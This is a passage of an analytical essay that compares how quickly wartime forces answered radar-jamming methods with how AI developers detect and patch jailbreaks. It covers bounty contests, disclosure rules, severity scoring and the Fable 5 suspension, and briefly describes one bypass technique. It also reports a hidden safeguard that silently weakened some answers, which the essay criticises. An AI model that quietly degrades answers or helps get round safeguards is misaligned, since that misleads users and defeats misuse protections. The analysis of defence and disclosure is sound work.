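RAND's other results suggest that a better spare would be trained on all the same data but have a different design. A thief would then know about as much as the attacker who had only Blue's training data, and Blue's accuracy against that attacker was 16%.

An AI developer could also keep a classifier in reserve. Jailbreakers couldn't probe it while it was off, but it wouldn't block anything either. Once the developer switched it on, an automated search for ways around it could start the same day. Alternatively, the developer could run a safeguard without letting users see when it acts.

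### Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic did this when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If a user asked for help building the most advanced AI models, such as work on the computing systems that train them, one safeguard made Fable 5 give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. By contrast, Fable 5 openly passed cybersecurity and biology requests to another model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

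Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the limits. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one, it said, can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a jailbreaker who can't tell whether he has succeeded is nearly as badly off as a wartime jammer.

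Anthropic had described the policy in the 319-page document published with the model, but users couldn't tell which answers it affected. Although it affected only about 3 requests in 10,000, any AI researcher who got a poor answer now had reason to wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Within hours, open-source developers objected, as did safety experts who usually agreed with the company. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters, though it found them frustrating, and called the hidden one the damaging part of the release.

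Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the limits visible. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), flagged requests now go to an Opus model, as they do in cybersecurity and biology. Openness also had a drawback, since the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The hidden safeguard had misled Anthropic's customers, most of whom weren't trying to bypass any safeguard. A developer can still withhold a classifier's threshold or training data without misleading anyone about the answers they receive. It can also run a detector that flags suspicious accounts for review without changing the answers.

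### Buying a jailbreak before anyone uses it

A developer can often learn of a new jailbreak before anyone uses it to do harm, because most people who look for jailbreaks aren't hostile to the developer. Many will report what they find for money or credit, or because they want the model to be safer. Wartime enemies seldom learned of each other's methods that early, and the Oslo report was a rare exception.

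Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan offered rewards for jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. In a public contest, people attacked an older model with similar protection. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours, and found no universal jailbreak. Two attempts produced jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded.

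The UK's AI Security Institute did better than the contest participants. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. The contest rules help explain the difference, because they denied participants programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and didn't let them back up and try again after a block. A contest that nobody wins is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard is strong.

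Bounties also attract only people willing to sell to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and those members won't sell their methods to the developer. Buying a method from someone else still helps if the group would have used the same method or a similar one. This is quite likely for simple, public techniques, and less likely for one that a skilled group has developed in secret.

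### Why some jailbreakers keep quiet

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak may have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite reporting route. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, that route is a bounty programme, which participants must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after the company has fixed it. They may also not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

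Other companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Some researchers therefore say nothing, and others publish on social media, where criminals can read the method before the developer has fixed it. Researchers could also sell the method on the black market. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so both would benefit from better terms for outside researchers. But their complaint about secrecy is based largely on the companies' published rules, which anyone can check.

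They want AI developers to adopt the practice that software companies worked out with security researchers. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, usually a few months, and then the researcher may publish. Since 1988, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has passed reports to every affected company and helped arrange the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. Like the British delay over Window, such an embargo allows time to prepare a defence, but its end date is known in advance.

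An embargo works only if the developer can produce a fix before it ends. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about even some jailbreaks, the embargo could end with the model still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal partly allows for this, because researchers could describe their work only in general terms and would keep the full prompts and harmful answers private.

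Anthropic already has a more open channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the US government suspended access to the model in June. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons, where a leak could do the most harm.

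### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Developers also disagree about which reports are urgent. Most grade jailbreaks by private rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a finding in one company's top category might barely interest another. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. It covers only cybersecurity and runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

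| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do more than existing tools allow |
| Breadth | The same method works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI |
| Discoverability | The method is public or easy to find |

The total sets a minimum. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

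The last criterion makes a jailbreak's severity depend partly on who knows about it. A method scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. This is sensible as a measure of danger, but it makes an unpublished jailbreak look less urgent, even though a criminal may have found it too.

Severity can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

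The scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 largely overlaps with Anthropic's first three criteria. Ferreira compares the scale to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. The Forum had already announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use this agreement heavily for jailbreaks and to publish how much they use it.

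## How fast the two sides adapted in the radar wars

Window gave the RAF about a month of much lower losses after Hamburg. By late August 1943 the Germans had a way of fighting at night that hardly depended on radar, and bomber losses had returned to their old level. A month was quick, though later responses took from a few days to a year and a half, and one was not tested for nine years.

Before a side can put a response into service, it has to notice that something has changed, understand what changed, build a remedy, and get it to trained crews. RAND's researchers put the later stages at hours to weeks and gave no figure for how long noticing takes. Wartime records include some dates for all four stages, but we can only count from the first sign that someone wrote down.

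### Freelance fighters over Berlin

Until the Hamburg raids, a German night fighter usually circled in its own box of sky while a ground controller with a radar guided it to one bomber at a time. Window filled the controller's radar screen with false echoes. The replacement method, called Wild Boar, sent fighters to the city under attack, where their crews looked for bombers against the light of the fires.

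The Government of Canada's official history quotes a radar operator whose crew had always worked in the old system. They first tried the new one over Berlin on 23 August, where they saw about twenty bombers and shot down two. The operator gave his radar no credit for this. The crew lacked the fuel to get home and landed at another airfield. Even after this success, they disliked hunting in a crowd.

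The Germans noticed the problem within minutes because their controllers could see the false echoes. Building a response took little longer, since the fighters and searchlights already existed. Most of the month probably went on organising crews and persuading them to drop the old method. The Germans kept improving the new method, and on 31 August their aircraft flew above the bombers and lit them up with parachute flares.

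The new system depended on a running commentary, in which a controller told all the fighters where the bombers seemed to be going, so one bad guess could mislead them all. On 29 September the controller at Stade decided that the target was Bremen. His fighters went there, and the guns at Bremen opened fire. He mistook the fighters' own flares for British target markers and announced that bombs were falling. The bombers were over Bochum, 120 miles away, and the RAF lost only 2.6% of them.

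R. V. Jones thought the length of the raid mattered most. Controllers usually discovered their mistakes, but this time the bombers had finished in under half an hour and left. He reasoned that a deception only had to outlast the raid, so the RAF should send smaller forces that bombed quickly. Three such raids in early October lost 0.8%, 1.2% and 2.7% of their aircraft, while raids by 500 or more aircraft averaged about 5%. Weather and distance also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, and a fairly small force sent on the long flight to Leipzig lost 4.5%. Arthur Harris, who wanted to drop as many bombs as possible on each target, kept the large raids.

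The British also attacked the commentary. On 22 October, in an operation called Corona, they had a German speaker begin broadcasting false instructions on the controllers' frequency. To sound convincing, he needed the right code words and procedures, which British listeners had spent three years collecting. The Germans recovered that same night. Some of their fighters had followed the bombers across Europe, and once bombs fell on Kassel, the controllers knew the target for certain. They directed 193 fighters there, and the Germans shot down 43 of the 569 bombers.

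### The SN-2 and the lost Ju 88

The Germans also needed a fighter radar that would work despite Window. The RAF's 30 cm strips worked against radars operating near 500 MHz, including the fighters' existing sets. The new SN-2 radar operated at around 90 MHz. A half-wavelength strip for that frequency would be about 1.7 metres long, so the RAF's strips had little effect on it. The British fighters' Serrate receivers also couldn't detect the SN-2.

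The first sign was therefore a fall in British fighters' radar contacts, which Lancaster Archive's *History of Serrate Radar* dates from 8 December 1943. But the fall could have had other causes. The squadron involved had just received old Mosquitoes with unreliable engines, which it replaced only in February and March. It was also trying new tactics, and when it flew close to the bombers, the bombers' signals swamped its Serrate screens. German crews might also have been leaving their old radars off because Window had made them useless.

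British losses meanwhile reached unprecedented levels in early 1944, and Harris had to withdraw about a third of his bombers from operations. The British couldn't identify the cause from the losses alone, because Wild Boar tactics, better commentary and fighters homing on the bombers' own radars would all have raised them. They could have found the SN-2's pulses by searching the airwaves, but its frequency was close to the 125 MHz of the Freya, a common German ground radar, so its signal may not have stood out among the Freyas'.

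At 4:25 in the morning on 13 July 1944, a Ju 88 night fighter landed on the emergency runway at Woodbridge in Suffolk. According to the air intelligence report reproduced by Aircrew Remembered, the pilot was completely lost and had apparently flown in the opposite direction from the one he intended. The British learned about Flensburg from this aircraft, which also carried an SN-2. The report is dated 16 July, three days after the landing.

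After that, according to Back to Normandy, British scientists could find a way to jam the radar within weeks. A glossary in the RAF Museum's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists Piperack, the airborne jammer built for the purpose.

The British needed about 246 days to get from the first fall in contacts to a working jammer, assuming the "weeks" between the Ju 88's landing and the jammer were four. The other 218 days passed before the landing. Engineers working twice as fast would have saved two weeks, while the same mistake by a pilot in February would have saved five months. Nobody can say how much longer the search would have lasted without that lucky landing.

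When the jamming began, the German night fighters' situation was already worsening in other ways. Allied armies were in France, where they would soon overrun airfields and warning radars, and the Luftwaffe was short of fuel. Bomber Command had already survived the worst months without this jamming, largely because it could replace its losses. In mid-1943 its planners expected it to grow from 70 squadrons to 95 by December.

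### Relearning in Korea

The United States ended the Second World War well ahead in jamming and then gave up its lead. *The Radar Eye Blinded* (Kuehl, 1992), a dissertation on American electronic warfare from 1945 to 1955, describes how specialists went home and the Air Force scrapped or sold most of the equipment. The pamphlet reprinted by the USAF Test Pilot School calls 1946 to 1949 the "ECM Holiday", after the abbreviation for electronic countermeasures. In 1948 and 1949, the Air Force had no aircraft that could fly an operational jamming mission.

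Recovery had started before the Korean War but had not gone far. In a test in Florida in January 1951, the Air Force planned to send fourteen B-50 bombers against a target, but only eight arrived. Together they had half the planned chaff capacity and 40% of the planned jamming. The B-29s sent to Korea were worse off. The radio operator also worked the jammers, whose controls were at the other end of a tunnel through the aircraft. He sat there on the lid of the chemical toilet, with no belt, oxygen or intercom.

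None of this mattered at first, because North Korea had few defences. Then Soviet-built MiG-15 jets arrived, with radar to direct them. On 23 October 1951 they shot down three of eight B-29s over Namsi and damaged the other five, and within days the Americans stopped bombing by day. The MiGs had no radar of their own, as far as anyone could confirm, so at night they needed searchlights to light up the bombers, and the searchlights needed radar to find them.

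That gave the bombers an obvious target for jamming, but the commanders in the Far East had banned chaff to keep the Soviet Union from learning about it. Kuehl considers the ban pointless, since the chaff in stock dated from 1945 and the Soviets almost certainly had samples. He is more sympathetic to hiding the newest jammers, which the Air Force might have needed in a nuclear war. The bombers' navigation system also interfered with their jammers, so crews often had to switch the jammers off on the bombing run, when they needed them most.

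On 10 June 1952, up to two dozen searchlights caught a small force over Kwaksan. The MiGs shot down two bombers, and a third limped away with more than 500 holes in it. Only one of the bombers had jammed the radar, and it escaped into the dark. The commanders lifted the ban in September, and two large raids that month gave a rough test of the difference:

| Raid | Unit | Bombers over target | Dropped chaff | Jammed | Reported fighter attacks |
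|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | 307th | 11 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 September | 98th | 12 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 30 September | 98th | 14 | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 September | 19th | 17 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Half of the bombers in the two units that used little chaff reported attacks, compared with one in 26 in the other rows of the table. The 98th flew last on the first raid and first on the second, so its position in the flying order doesn't explain its good results. But both of the rows with few attacks are for the 98th, so it may simply have had better crews.

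In the last six months of the war, searchlights locked on to bombers 114 times, and jamming or chaff broke the lock in 87 cases. The Air Force lost no B-29s to enemy action after January 1953. Other changes had also helped by then. Crews avoided moonlight and the altitudes where their engines left contrails, and Marine night fighters hunted the MiGs. Planners also cut the gap between bombers from three minutes to one, much as Jones had recommended nine years earlier, so a raid spent about a third as long over the target.

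The Americans started dropping chaff nearly nine months after the first coordinated night attack by searchlights and fighters, on 23 December 1951. They had noticed the threat at once, understood it, and already had the countermeasures, but they lacked permission to use them and enough trained operators for the jammers. Bombers did not get a full-time jamming operator until September 1952, and about half of the old chaff they loaded for the two big raids never left the aircraft because the strips broke or the dispensers got stuck.

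### The first missiles over North Vietnam

On 23 July 1965, an American aircraft picked up the signal of a Soviet-designed missile radar over North Vietnam. That was one day before a missile from an SA-2 battery destroyed an F-4 fighter and damaged the three flying with it, according to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history.

The SA-2 had also been around for years. It entered service in 1957 and shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. The Air Force had responded mainly by planning for bombers to fly in low, beneath the radar's view. That was reasonable for a nuclear attack, but it removed much of the reason to develop high-altitude jammers, and the Air Force cancelled an expensive one intended for the B-52. American intelligence also watched the North Vietnamese build their first missile sites.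 The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *First In, Last Out* explains that Washington did not let pilots attack them, mainly because it feared killing Soviet technicians and widening the war.

Fighters over North Vietnam therefore flew low too, which put them within range of guns. Light and medium guns accounted for 90% of American losses up to the end of 1965. The missile did much of its damage indirectly, by forcing aircraft down to where these guns could hit them.

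The SA-2's radar, called Fan Song, tracked the target aircraft and the missile at the same time, and a computer radioed steering commands to the missile. In October 1965, specialised EB-66 aircraft began jamming this tracking from a distance. As the missile sites multiplied, the EB-66s had to operate from farther away, which weakened their jamming, so fighters needed their own jammers.

The Air Force had been testing such a jammer, in a pod hung under the wing, since 1963. An early version disappointed in service. An improved one went to Thailand in the autumn of 1966, where pilots worked out how to use it. On 8 October, twelve F-105 fighter-bombers attacked an oil depot near Hanoi. In one group of four, the leader's pods failed and his wingman had none, and both came under heavy fire. The other two switched on their pods and met much less fire. Another four, all with working pods, flew straight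 in at 12,000 to 16,000 feet and saw no missiles or shell bursts.

One raid is weak evidence, but the pods became standard equipment early in 1967, about 18 months after the first loss. A prototype already existed when the first missile flew. Most of the delay came from making the pods reliable, producing enough of them and learning to fly with them.

### Jamming in formation

A single jamming pod was too weak to hide an aircraft for long, so four aircraft flew together and let their jamming overlap. One wing spread each group of four over about 3,500 feet horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically. The missile's warhead could destroy an aircraft within 150 to 200 feet, so a missile aimed at the middle of the patch of noise would probably miss all four. If the pilots flew closer together, the patch shrank, and a missile aimed at it was more likely to hit one of them.

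This protection restricted how pilots could fly. They couldn't turn steeply without pointing the strongest jamming away from the radar, and this limit made it harder to watch for MiGs behind them. They sometimes dived on their targets at 30 degrees instead of the ideal 45 to 60, which made their attacks less accurate. The protection also ended at burn-through, about 8 to 10 nautical miles from the missile site for an aircraft with two pods.

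The Fan Song radar crews adapted too. At first, a Fan Song doubled its pulse rate shortly before a launch, which gave American pilots 30 to 40 seconds' warning. The crews learned to take their early tracking from other radars, keep the Fan Song silent until the aircraft was in range, and start at the higher rate. They also learned to fire at the source of the jamming, using two or more widely separated radars to work out its range.

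In November 1967 missiles shot down eight American aircraft in four days. An investigating team found two causes. Some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band that the jamming pods covered. Pilots whose bombing was guided by ground radar had also flown close together so that their bombs would land close together. The Air Force immediately told crews to spread out and retuned the pods. The losses were easier to notice than the slow fall in Serrate contacts had been, and the remedy needed no new hardware.

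The following month, American pods began to jam the beacon on the back of the missile, which the crew on the ground needed to steer it, instead of the tracking radar. From then until the bombing restrictions of April 1968, missile crews fired nearly 500 missiles at the F-105s that hunted missile sites, and shot down three of them. Two of those had been jamming the tracking radar instead. Nalty also records that a device that created false echoes failed. The North Vietnamese fired so furiously at the echoes that the real aircraft seemed bound to get hit, so the Air Force replaced the device.

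### Missiles fired for each aircraft

The usual measure of this contest is the number of missiles North Vietnam fired for each aircraft it shot down. The best-supported figures come from Nalty, who quotes a Stanford laboratory director as putting the number at 35 before the October 1966 tests and 60 afterwards, so each missile became about 40% less likely to shoot down an aircraft. *US Aircraft Losses over Vietnam*, a tally posted on a defence forum, covers more years, but its percentages for 1966 don't match its own totals, and its ratio for 1967 is only 33. The table therefore uses Nalty's figures for those two years.

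| Period | Missiles fired per aircraft lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 1965 | 12 to 18 | USAF Test Pilot School; forum tally |
| Before the pod tests of October 1966 | 35 | Nalty |
| After the tests | 60 | Nalty |
| 1968 | 107 | Forum tally |
| 1972 | 87 | Forum tally |

The figure for 1968 is based on three losses, and a fourth would have lowered it to about 80. The rise from 1965 to 1966 came before the pods were in general use, so it must have had another cause, probably that pilots had learned to dodge and missile crews fired more freely. A pilot who saw an SA-2 coming could often escape it by turning sharply up or down.

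Air Force loss rates in the same region were four times higher before jamming pods became standard than afterwards, but the targets, the weather and both sides' experience had also changed. Nalty calls this evidence far from conclusive. Pilots had fewer doubts, and one said the pods had turned the loss rate upside down.

### The B-52 raids of December 1972

Both sides had several years to prepare for the last big air campaign of the Vietnam War, in December 1972, when the United States sent B-52s to bomb Hanoi and Haiphong at night. American planners thought that 12 missile battalions surrounded Hanoi and 9 surrounded Haiphong. They also expected a fierce response from the MiGs, but the MiG pilots had little experience flying at night and mostly helped by reporting the bombers' altitude to the missile crews.

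North Vietnam was installing modified gun radars at its missile sites, a new tactic that let crews switch from the two bands the Americans jammed most heavily to a higher one. The Americans improvised a response with a jammer they already had on board, which was designed for use against fighter radars.

The campaign was planned for three nights but lasted eleven days, and missiles shot down 15 B-52s. The bombers first came in along similar routes, and the planners varied the routes and timing after the early losses. By the end, the B-52s were flying to their targets unmolested. The pamphlet reprinted by the USAF Test Pilot School attributes this to North Vietnam running out of missiles. Because the tactics changed and the missiles ran out within the same few days, we can't tell how much the planners' fast adaptation reduced losses.

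### Israel in 1973 and 1982

The war of October 1973 repeated the start of the Vietnam contest in a much shorter time. Israeli jammers could counter the SA-2 and SA-3 missiles that Egypt and Syria had, but not the newer SA-6, because its radars used frequencies that no earlier Soviet missile system had. Israeli pilots flew lower to get beneath the radar and came within range of radar-directed guns, as the Americans had in 1965, and Israel lost many aircraft.

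Israel noticed the problem at first contact, but the war lasted less than a month, which left little time to understand it and build a response. Israel adjusted its equipment and tactics and asked the United States for jamming pods and chaff dispensers, but suffered heavy losses before these arrived. It didn't have 18 months to develop a pod, so its partial recovery depended on the work the United States had already done during the Vietnam War.

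Before Israel attacked the Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in June 1982, it located the sites and recorded how their radars worked. It then jammed the radars and the Syrians' voice radio while striking the sites, partly with missiles that homed in on radar signals, and the Syrian defence collapsed.

The nine-year gap is a poor measure of how fast Israel could adapt, because no comparable battle in between forced it to hurry. The gap does show what a side can do with a long pause if it knows which opponent it will face. Britain entered the Falklands War that same year prepared for the wrong opponent. The Royal Navy's equipment was designed to counter Soviet weapons, but Argentina fired French-built Exocet missiles. The navy's warning receivers failed to detect the launches, and it lost two ships to seven Exocets.

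### Satellite signals and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought many short cycles of adaptation, but jammers also have an advantage over GPS that comes from distance. A GPS-guided shell steers by signals from satellites some 20,000 km away. A jammer 20 km from the shell is a thousand times closer, and signal strength falls with the square of distance, so at the same power the jammer's signal arrives a million times stronger. Russian jamming has made these shells much less accurate. Better antennas and receivers can recover some of the accuracy, but the jammers will still be much closer than the satellites.

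Small drones are easier to change. When jamming blocks a drone's control link, a workshop can fit a radio for another frequency, and the opponent must then find that frequency and build or retune a jammer for it. Cheap parts and workshops close to the front shorten the building and fielding stages that took so long in Vietnam. The pilot also knows at once that the video has cut out, although he may not know whether jamming or a fault caused it. Some units avoid radio jamming by guiding drones through fibre-optic cable. A single cycle length for the whole war would mean little, because swapping a drone's radio and redesigning a shell's receiver are very different jobs.

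### Whether the faster side won

The datable cases from 1943 to 1982 compare as follows:

| Method | Answer | Adaptation time | Slowest step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window, July 1943 | Wild Boar fighters | About 1 month | Reorganising crews | British losses back to their earlier level |
| SN-2 radar, by December 1943 | British jamming | About 8 months | Noticing and identifying the radar | An answer, but after the worst losses |
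| Searchlights with MiGs, December 1951 | Chaff | Nearly 9 months | Permission | No B-29s lost after January 1953 |
| SA-2 missiles, July 1965 | Pods flown in formation | 15 months to successful tests, about 18 to general use | Building and fielding | Each missile about 40% less effective after the tests |
| New Fan Song frequency, November 1967 | Retuned pods, wider formations | Probably days or weeks | Finding the cause | Pods stayed in use |
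| SA-6 missiles, October 1973 | Pods, chaff and new tactics | Weeks for a partial answer | Obtaining equipment | Heavy Israeli losses first; success in 1982 |

The Germans gained the most from speed. They recovered in a month after Hamburg, which took away an advantage the British had held back for more than a year. They were also much quicker to exploit the SN-2 radar than the British were to find it. But they still lost, because Britain and its allies could build bombers and train crews faster than German fighters could destroy them.

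In Korea, the Americans were slow at almost everything but still lost few bombers. Over the whole war, they lost 74 B-29s in more than 21,000 flights. The Air Force attributed 39 of those losses to operational causes, though battle damage surely contributed to some. The MiG force had a weakness that it couldn't remove by quickly changing tactics. Its aircraft had no radar, so pilots had to see a bomber before they could hit it, and the searchlights that lit up the bombers relied on a radar that chaff from 1945 could still fool.

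The number of missiles fired also explains much of what happened over North Vietnam. By the forum tally, missile crews fired about 18 missiles for each aircraft they shot down in 1965 and 87 in 1972, so the Americans had made each missile only a fifth as effective. But the crews fired 22 times as many missiles, 4,244 against 194, and American losses to missiles rose from 11 aircraft to 49. The 1965 firings all came in about five months, so the yearly comparison exaggerates the growth. Better technique did not keep American losses from rising, at least until the crews ran out of missiles.

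Speed also helps only at the stage causing the delay. Better engineers would have done little for the British in early 1944 or for the B-29 crews in 1952, and better intelligence would not have put pods on fighters in 1965. Of the four stages, noticing varied the most in length, from minutes over Hamburg to seven months with the SN-2. It was quick when screens filled with false echoes or eight aircraft were lost in four days, but slow when the only evidence was that a receiver had gone quiet.

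## How fast AI developers repair a bypass

AI developers can, in principle, repair a safeguard much faster than wartime engineers could answer a new radar. The British had to build a jammer for the SN-2 radar and fit it to aircraft, while a developer can update a classifier on its own servers for every user at once. RAND's researchers expected that attacks on AI would often be trivial to patch once detected. The best-documented case is Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which took at most 18 days. Negotiations with the US government may have taken up much of that time.

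### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within three days of the release, the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it.

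| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Washington time | Anthropic receives an export-control order and suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered access by any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

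### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. In its view, the technique only got through requests that were probably harmless and were blocked as a safety margin. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

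These tests show that the vulnerabilities in the report were easy to find, but not how much the same bypass would have helped with harder ones, where the underlying model is better than its competitors. Anthropic also wrote that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. That claim is more important, but the company published less evidence for it.

The government published very little of its case. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that its stated concern was that hostile actors could jailbreak the models to get around their protections against misuse. The government did not release the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic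 Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a fuller case for intervention, arguing that if Fable 5 were easy to jailbreak, it could pose the kind of foreseeable national security risk that might lead a government to intervene with any other technology.

The argument depends on how easy the safeguards were to break. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order harder to justify on technical grounds alone.

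The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Bove also cites a report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Rep. Liccardo's office told the Commerce Department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that the department's action appeared to be a significant new use of export-control powers.

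Other critics thought the safeguards were too weak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) probably refers to a public claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, rather than to Amazon's report. Anthropic contested that claim, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*.

### Repair time and negotiating time

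Anthropic hasn't said when its new classifier was ready, so outsiders can't tell exactly how long each step took within the 18 days. By the end of 12 June, Anthropic had already reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it knew roughly what it had to block. The rest of the period included a joint review of the evidence with the government and Amazon, training the classifier, CAISI's tests and the talks.

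The return of Mythos 5 suggests that the talks took up much of this time. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it from 26 June. That decision was about whom to trust with the model and probably didn't depend on a better filter for Fable 5.

According to the Miami Herald, co-founder Tom Brown and policy head Sarah Heck led the talks for Anthropic, while Amodei, who had publicly clashed with the administration, stayed out to reduce friction. By the end, Anthropic had made several promises that had little to do with Amazon's report, such as early government access to future models and computing power for government research.

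RAND estimated that developing a patch takes days to weeks. If Anthropic needed one week to build and test the classifier, it spent the other 11 days on something else. Development time didn't account for all of the delay in Korea either, where the Americans had chaff in stock for months before commanders let crews drop it.

Fable 5 is also an unusual test of repair speed because the model was suspended. A developer normally keeps its model in service while it works on a repair, so a slow repair gives attackers more time. During the suspension, nobody could use the bypass, but customers had to wait for the model to return.

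### The cost of the new classifier

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. That claim matters because users can try again. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user would have an even chance of getting at least one answer in 69 tries.

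The repair also made the model more annoying to use, because the classifier now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Users had already complained about the restrictions in the first release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

This side effect was hard to avoid, because honest programmers also routinely ask models to find and fix flaws in code. Blocking a jailbreak that depends on a strange string of symbols affects far fewer legitimate users, since hardly anyone else types one. Radar designers faced a similar trade-off with Doppler filters.

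A chatbot developer has to count the harmless requests that a patch blocks, and reducing that number can take longer than making the patch. Anthropic, for example, took until August to narrow Fable 5's biology filter. RAND's retraining experiment didn't measure how often its patch blocked harmless requests, so the patch seemed to have almost no drawbacks.

### One prompt, one technique or a whole class

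Developers can patch a jailbreak by blocking a single prompt, a technique, or a class of techniques. Blocking a single prompt is easiest, because the developer can search for its exact wording. Blocking a technique requires recognising the same trick in other words and on other subjects. Blocking a class also requires stopping related tricks that the developer hasn't seen, such as a request in Morse code when all the known examples used a different cipher.

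Jailbreakers rely on the fact that patching a prompt may not block the technique behind it. When Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI collected public jailbreaks for their leaderboard, they rewrote most of them because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions in wide circulation. They thought it reasonable to assume that the underlying mechanisms would still work. Their results on Grok 4.5 suggest that this assumption held for at least that model.

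Old jailbreaks can also keep working through several releases. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) counted how many jailbreaks collected by the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN still worked on successive Claude models. There were 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the test of Fable 5 short, so 11 is a minimum.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the count of 91 working jailbreaks because the two groups counted different things. A jailbreak can "work" in a much weaker sense than FAR.AI required, for example by unlocking a single behaviour. The fall from 91 to 11 is still good evidence that Anthropic improved its defences against known methods, but we can learn little from it about how dangerous the remaining 11 were.

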